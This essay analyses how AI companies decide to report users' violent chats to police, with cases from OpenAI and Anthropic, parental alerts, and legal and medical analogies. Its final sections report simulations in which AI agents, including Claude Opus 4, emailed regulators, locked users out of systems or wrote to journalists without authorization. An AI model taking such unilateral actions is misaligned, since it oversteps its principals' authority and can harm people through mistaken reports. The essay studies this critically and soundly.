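In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort's law journal commentary, *Closing the Reporting Gap*. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning".

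In February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Once her name was public, it found she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

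O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals some months before the letter. The new criteria allow for the possibility that someone planning violence will not mention a target, a weapon or a date to ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

That statement is hard to test, because anyone who now applies the criteria to this account already knows what its owner did. A looser rule would also cover other accounts that looked similar in June 2025 but whose owners never hurt anyone, and the letter doesn't say how many there were.

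The old criteria may have failed because of the word "imminent". The shooting was eight months away, so a reviewer who judged that no attack was imminent was probably right. How soon an attack may come determines how fast the police need to respond, but they may want to know about a serious plan long before its date. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Basic v. Levinson*, only probability and magnitude would have mattered, and the magnitude of a mass shooting is large even if its probability is small.

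The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. After the shooting, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police said officers had visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. Given that history, the chats might have meant more to the police than they did to OpenAI's reviewers, though nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack.

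### From automatic flag to referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation now reaches the police. The table's last column adds what each stage can miss.

| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Software scans messages and behaviour for signs of a violation | Coded language, danger that shows only across many chats, a banned user's new account |
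| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged chat in context, then dismiss it, ban the user or escalate | Intentions the user never typed, urgent cases waiting in a queue |
| Deeper investigation | For a small subset of cases, staff assess the risk with structured criteria, and mental-health experts help with difficult ones | Facts outside the chat, such as guns in the home |
| Referral | OpenAI tells the police if the risk to others is imminent and credible | Serious plans with no date, police who cannot act in time |

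Each stage receives only what the previous one passed on, so better judgment at the end cannot recover a case that the software missed. Queues can also delay review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material they receive.

Reviewers can mistake a ban for a solution. A ban prevents the user from getting further help from that account, but it does nothing about what the user intends, and it stops the company from seeing what the user says next. The Tumbler Ridge user opened another account after being banned.

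### A hypothetical example with rare attackers

So few chatbot users have real plans for serious violence that even an excellent system will mostly flag people who have none. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million users, and 50 of them discuss a real plan for an attack in one year. The software flags 90% of those 50 users and one in 1,000 of the rest. Reviewers forward 80% of the flagged real plans and 1% of the false flags to investigators, who decide which cases to refer.

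| Stage | Users with a real plan | Other users | Share with a real plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 100 million | 0.00005% |
| Flagged by software | 45 | 100,000 | 0.045% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 36 | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Referred under strict criteria | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| Referred under looser criteria | 32 | 400 | 7.4% |

The looser criteria lead to 364 more people being referred, of whom 14, or one in 26, have a real plan. By the rule from the first section, the change is worthwhile if stopping one plan is worth more than 26 police contacts. If the police stop only half of the plans they hear about, stopping one has to be worth more than 52 contacts.

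Most people would probably accept 52 short visits from a police officer to prevent a mass shooting. They might not if some of those visits ended in weeks of detention, or if most of the 14 plans would never have been carried out. Whether the referrals are acceptable therefore depends on what the police do with them, which the chatbot company doesn't control.

Even under the looser criteria, 18 of the 50 plans go unreported, and 14 of those never reach the investigators. A company that responds to a tragedy by changing only its referral criteria cannot find those 14.

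Real data would also be much harder to interpret than this table. If no attack follows a police visit, the police may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan. The sepsis researchers could at least check whether patients fell ill.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police or other authorities, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not break the total down by country or type of threat. It also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or how many conversations it had screened. Without these details, readers can't tell from the number whether OpenAI reports too much or too little.

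OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. One is about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his young son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had to judge how serious he was without seeing what ChatGPT had said to him.

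OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including the number of referrals by country or its error rates.

Anthropic publishes no count of its referrals over violence. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) does give figures for bans, which can follow from many kinds of violation. In the first half of 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. This is not an error rate for all bans, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. Mistaken referrals are harder to correct than mistaken bans because they can lead to arrests, which nobody can fully undo.

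Several of Anthropic's referrals have become public:

- In August a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that he wrote the messages on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic contacted the police on the following Tuesday.
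- In September a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, and a human team reported them. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she described using AI like a "diary", according to Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*.
- Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reports that police in South Korea visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters, and found no dangerous materials.

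None of these outcomes proves that Anthropic was wrong to report. Someone who says he has bought a rifle and names a victim has given the police good reason to check, even if he later calls it a joke. But outsiders can't tell where Anthropic's threshold for reporting lies. Its privacy policy, as Constantin quotes it, permits disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. If a government requests data without a valid legal order, Anthropic provides it only in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. Brinsa argues that such policies describe what the company may do but not how staff decide when to do it.

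Two of those three threats were against Anthropic, which could affect its threshold for reporting. A company bears the full loss if it ignores a threat against its own staff, while most of the harm from a needless police visit falls on the person it reports. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified users to the police even when its security staff doubted their threats. This resembles banks' defensive reporting, though three known cases and one local news report are too little evidence to show a pattern.

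### Alerts to parents

A parent can check on a teenager within minutes, and this usually does less harm than a police visit. The threshold for alerting a parent should therefore be lower than for calling the police.

ChatGPT lets parents link their account to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if its software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The alert contains only what the parent needs to support the teenager. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

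These alerts have done poorly in tests. When Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, tried the new parental controls in October 2025, an alert about a conversation on suicide took about a day to arrive. A year later, Chakarian covered a report that the alerts were still failing (*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The advocacy group Common Sense Media also tested ChatGPT for Teens at length and called it an unacceptable risk, with failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

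These tests measure how often a system fails to raise an alert when it should. An equally useful test would count the false alerts parents get when a teenager is writing a sad short story or studying *Romeo and Juliet*. A parent who receives several of those may ignore the next alert, and the teenager may move to a chatbot the parent doesn't know about. Testers should also vary irrelevant details, such as the laboratory results that made the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health disappear.

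A good alert can still go to the wrong person. If a teenager is in distress because a parent is violent, telling that parent may make things worse. The reviewers need to consider what the teenager has said about home as well as how serious the distress is.

### The case for reporting more, and its costs

Attackers often tell someone beforehand. The *Safe School Initiative* (2002), a US Secret Service and Department of Education study of 37 school attacks, found that in 81% of them at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning it. Some young people may now tell a chatbot. A classmate might be too frightened or loyal to report a threat, but a company with a review team can't use those reasons to excuse not reporting one.

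The 81% figure describes attackers, though, and we can infer little from it about people who talk about attacks. Many more of those people are angry, joking, writing fiction or testing what the chatbot will do than are planning an attack. A report that reaches the police can also do harm. Van Dort notes that officers who arrive unexpectedly can startle people, and the encounter can escalate. The risk is greater for someone in a mental-health crisis.

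People lose privacy even when no one calls the police, because staff have to read many private conversations to find the few that matter. In the hypothetical example, staff read the conversations of 100,000 people who have no plan, including some of the most private things people write.

People who know this may say less. Someone with violent thoughts who is afraid of a police visit may not mention them to a chatbot that would have encouraged treatment. Others may switch to an open model that runs on their own computer, where nobody is monitoring. OpenAI seems to give such concerns more weight when the danger is to the user alone. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

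Van Dort explains that the U.S. Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but that no U.S. law requires it to. She would require providers to report serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. Her model is the duty to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Companies that fail in that duty can be fined up to $850,000.

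Independent experts could apply one threshold to every company's users and, unlike a company, would not be judging threats against their own staff. But fining providers for missed reports without penalizing needless ones would push them towards reporting everything, as banks do in Takáts's model.

Reports of abuse images also need less judgment than reports of threats. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the national centre in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from software that matches files against a list of known images. No such list exists for threats, and the same sentence may be a plan from one user and a line of dialogue from another.

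### What therapists must do

Therapists have faced this problem for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman when she returned from abroad. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that no one take further steps to commit him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

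Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps, depending on the case. The court said that a patient's confidentiality must give way when disclosure is needed to prevent danger to others.

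The psychologist in that case had promptly escalated to the police, but it didn't help. The police could hold Poddar only briefly, while Tarasoff could have avoided him if she had known. Fulfilling a duty to protect depends on whether the person warned can act on the warning, which a count of referrals does not measure.

A therapist has advantages over a chatbot company. The therapist has met the patient, can ask further questions, and can offer more treatment or arrange a hospital stay. The company sees text from someone whose name may be false, and it often can't tell who the victim would be. A California statute later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A user who fantasises about shooting people in general might fall outside that rule.

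One of the judges in *Tarasoff* warned that a duty to warn would discourage people from seeking treatment and so lead to more violence. Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing homicide rates as different states adopted different laws. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have avoided therapy or withheld things from their therapists, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The states also differed in other ways, and 5% is a surprisingly large effect for a law that affects few killers, so the estimate should not settle the matter. But it gives chatbot companies a reason to measure how many people stop seeking help for fear of being reported, which none appears to have done.

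### What "reasonable suspicion" means to paediatricians

American doctors must report child abuse when they have a "reasonable suspicion" of it, or meet a similarly worded standard. In *Reasonable Suspicion* (2005), Levi and Brown asked 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania how likely abuse had to be for a suspicion to count as reasonable.

| Probability of abuse needed | Share of paediatricians | Implied cost of a missed case, in needless reports |
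|---|---|---|
| 10 to 35% | 35% | 3 to 10 |
| 40 to 50% | 25% | 2 to 2.5 |
| 60 to 70% | 25% | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| 75% or more | 15% | 1.3 or less |

The last column applies the rule that the threshold equals *c* / *L*, and isn't part of the survey. By that rule, a doctor who waits for a probability of 75% treats a missed case of abuse as hardly worse than a needless report, a view few doctors would say they hold.

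If each doctor acted on the threshold they stated, about one paediatrician in three would report a case in which the child had a 38% chance of having been abused. Even if all of them examined the child equally well and agreed on the 38%, the child's protection would depend on which doctor was on duty.

Levi and Brown also asked doctors how high abuse would have to rank on a list of possible explanations for an injury before they had a reasonable suspicion of it. Nearly half would suspect abuse even if it ranked fifth or lower. The fifth most likely explanation can't have a probability above 20%, yet many of these doctors had said they would need a much higher probability. In all, 85% of the doctors gave contradictory answers to the two questions. Specialists in child abuse also disagreed when Levi later asked them similar questions, so more expertise doesn't resolve the disagreement.

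"Credible and imminent" leaves at least as much room for interpretation. A company that wants its reviewers to agree should give them examples of cases that meet the threshold and cases that don't, then check how often they reach the same decision when working separately. Otherwise the threshold will depend on who is on shift, and a model trained on the reviewers' past decisions will learn a mixture of their thresholds.

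### Models that report wrongdoing themselves

In the cases so far, software flagged a chat and a person decided whether to call the police. An AI agent with access to email can report conduct without a person making that decision. Anthropic found that some of its models did so in simulations.

The *Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on testing those models before release, describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an agent inside a fictional drug company. The model had been told to act boldly in service of its values, and it found files suggesting that the company had falsified safety data from a clinical trial. It emailed the Food and Drug Administration to report this without asking anyone. In other simulations it locked users out of their systems or wrote to journalists.

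This happened when the wrongdoing was flagrant, the model could run commands or send email, and its instructions encouraged initiative. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had done the same, but less readily. It said such reports were perhaps appropriate in principle, but warned that the model could make a mistaken report if a user gave it incomplete or misleading information.

Other companies' models behave similarly. Theo Browne, a software developer, turned the drug-company scenario into a test called *SnitchBench* (2025). The test varies whether the instructions tell the agent to act boldly and whether it has only email or also a command line. Simon Willison ran a version of it and found that DeepSeek-R1 also wrote to the press.

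*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes more systematically, across varied scenarios of staged misconduct. Model families differed widely in how often they reported the misconduct to outsiders. A line in the instructions encouraging moral behaviour raised the rate substantially. Making the task more complex lowered the rate, as did providing more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent other obvious things to do.

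None of those changes makes the misconduct more serious or the evidence stronger. A busy agent with a long checklist may have found the same fraud as an idle one and reported it less often. In the terms of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, the prompt changed the threshold for reporting. An auditor whose decision to report fraud depended on workload would not be applying a standard of materiality.

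Using Petri (2025), a tool in which one AI model tests another in invented scenarios, Anthropic found that whether models reported misconduct depended partly on how much freedom they had and whether company leaders were involved. Some models also tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that these models were following the pattern of a familiar story, with secret memos and a cover-up, more than weighing the harm.

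These results come from simulations, and a model may act differently when it suspects a test. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this and found fewer signs of suspicion in their scenarios than in comparable earlier work. The simulations also contain far more crime than ordinary offices do, so even if an agent did well in them, most of the companies it accused in real use might be honest.

### What developers tell models to do

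Anthropic and OpenAI have both told their models not to report misconduct to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts that reporting severe misconduct could be right in principle, once other options have run out. But for now, Anthropic wants Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option". Its reasons are that Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how models should behave, said in 2025 that a model should not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, and named whistleblowing as an example.

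This rule limits the model's authority, so like the procurement agent's spending limit in the first section, it applies even if the model is certain of the fraud and right about its importance. The model may still tell the user that something looks wrong or refuse to continue. Claude's constitution also lets Claude report a concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to approve this has done so.

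The rule has a drawback, and the constitution acknowledges that the rule may depart from how an exemplary professional would behave. A human accountant who finds that a drug company is hiding deaths can go to the regulator, and in many countries the law protects her. If agents take over her work and never report anything outside the company, executives who want to commit fraud will have fewer people around them who might report it, and telling the user doesn't help when the user is committing the fraud.

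A designated channel could reduce *c*, the harm from a false alarm. A company could let its agents send concerns to the audit committee, which already hears about illegal acts from human auditors. Committee members could check facts that the agent can't see and would have the authority to call a regulator. A false alarm would take up some of their time but would not put an innocent manager under investigation. Because *c* would be lower, the agent could use a lower threshold than it would need for writing to the authorities. The channel would fail if the committee were involved in the fraud.

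Such an agent would still need to judge what is worth sending, and the published experiments give little reason to trust its judgment yet. A better test would give the agent four versions of the same files, with the same instructions, tools and workload each time. The hidden data would concern either deaths or a few mild headaches, and the evidence would be either a signed order to delete records or an ambiguous remark in an email. The agent should always send the committee the signed order about deaths. It should probably also send the ambiguous remark about deaths, worded as a question, since the committee can find out what the remark meant. An agent that treated all four versions alike would be reacting to signs of a scandal without weighing the severity of the harm or the strength of the evidence.
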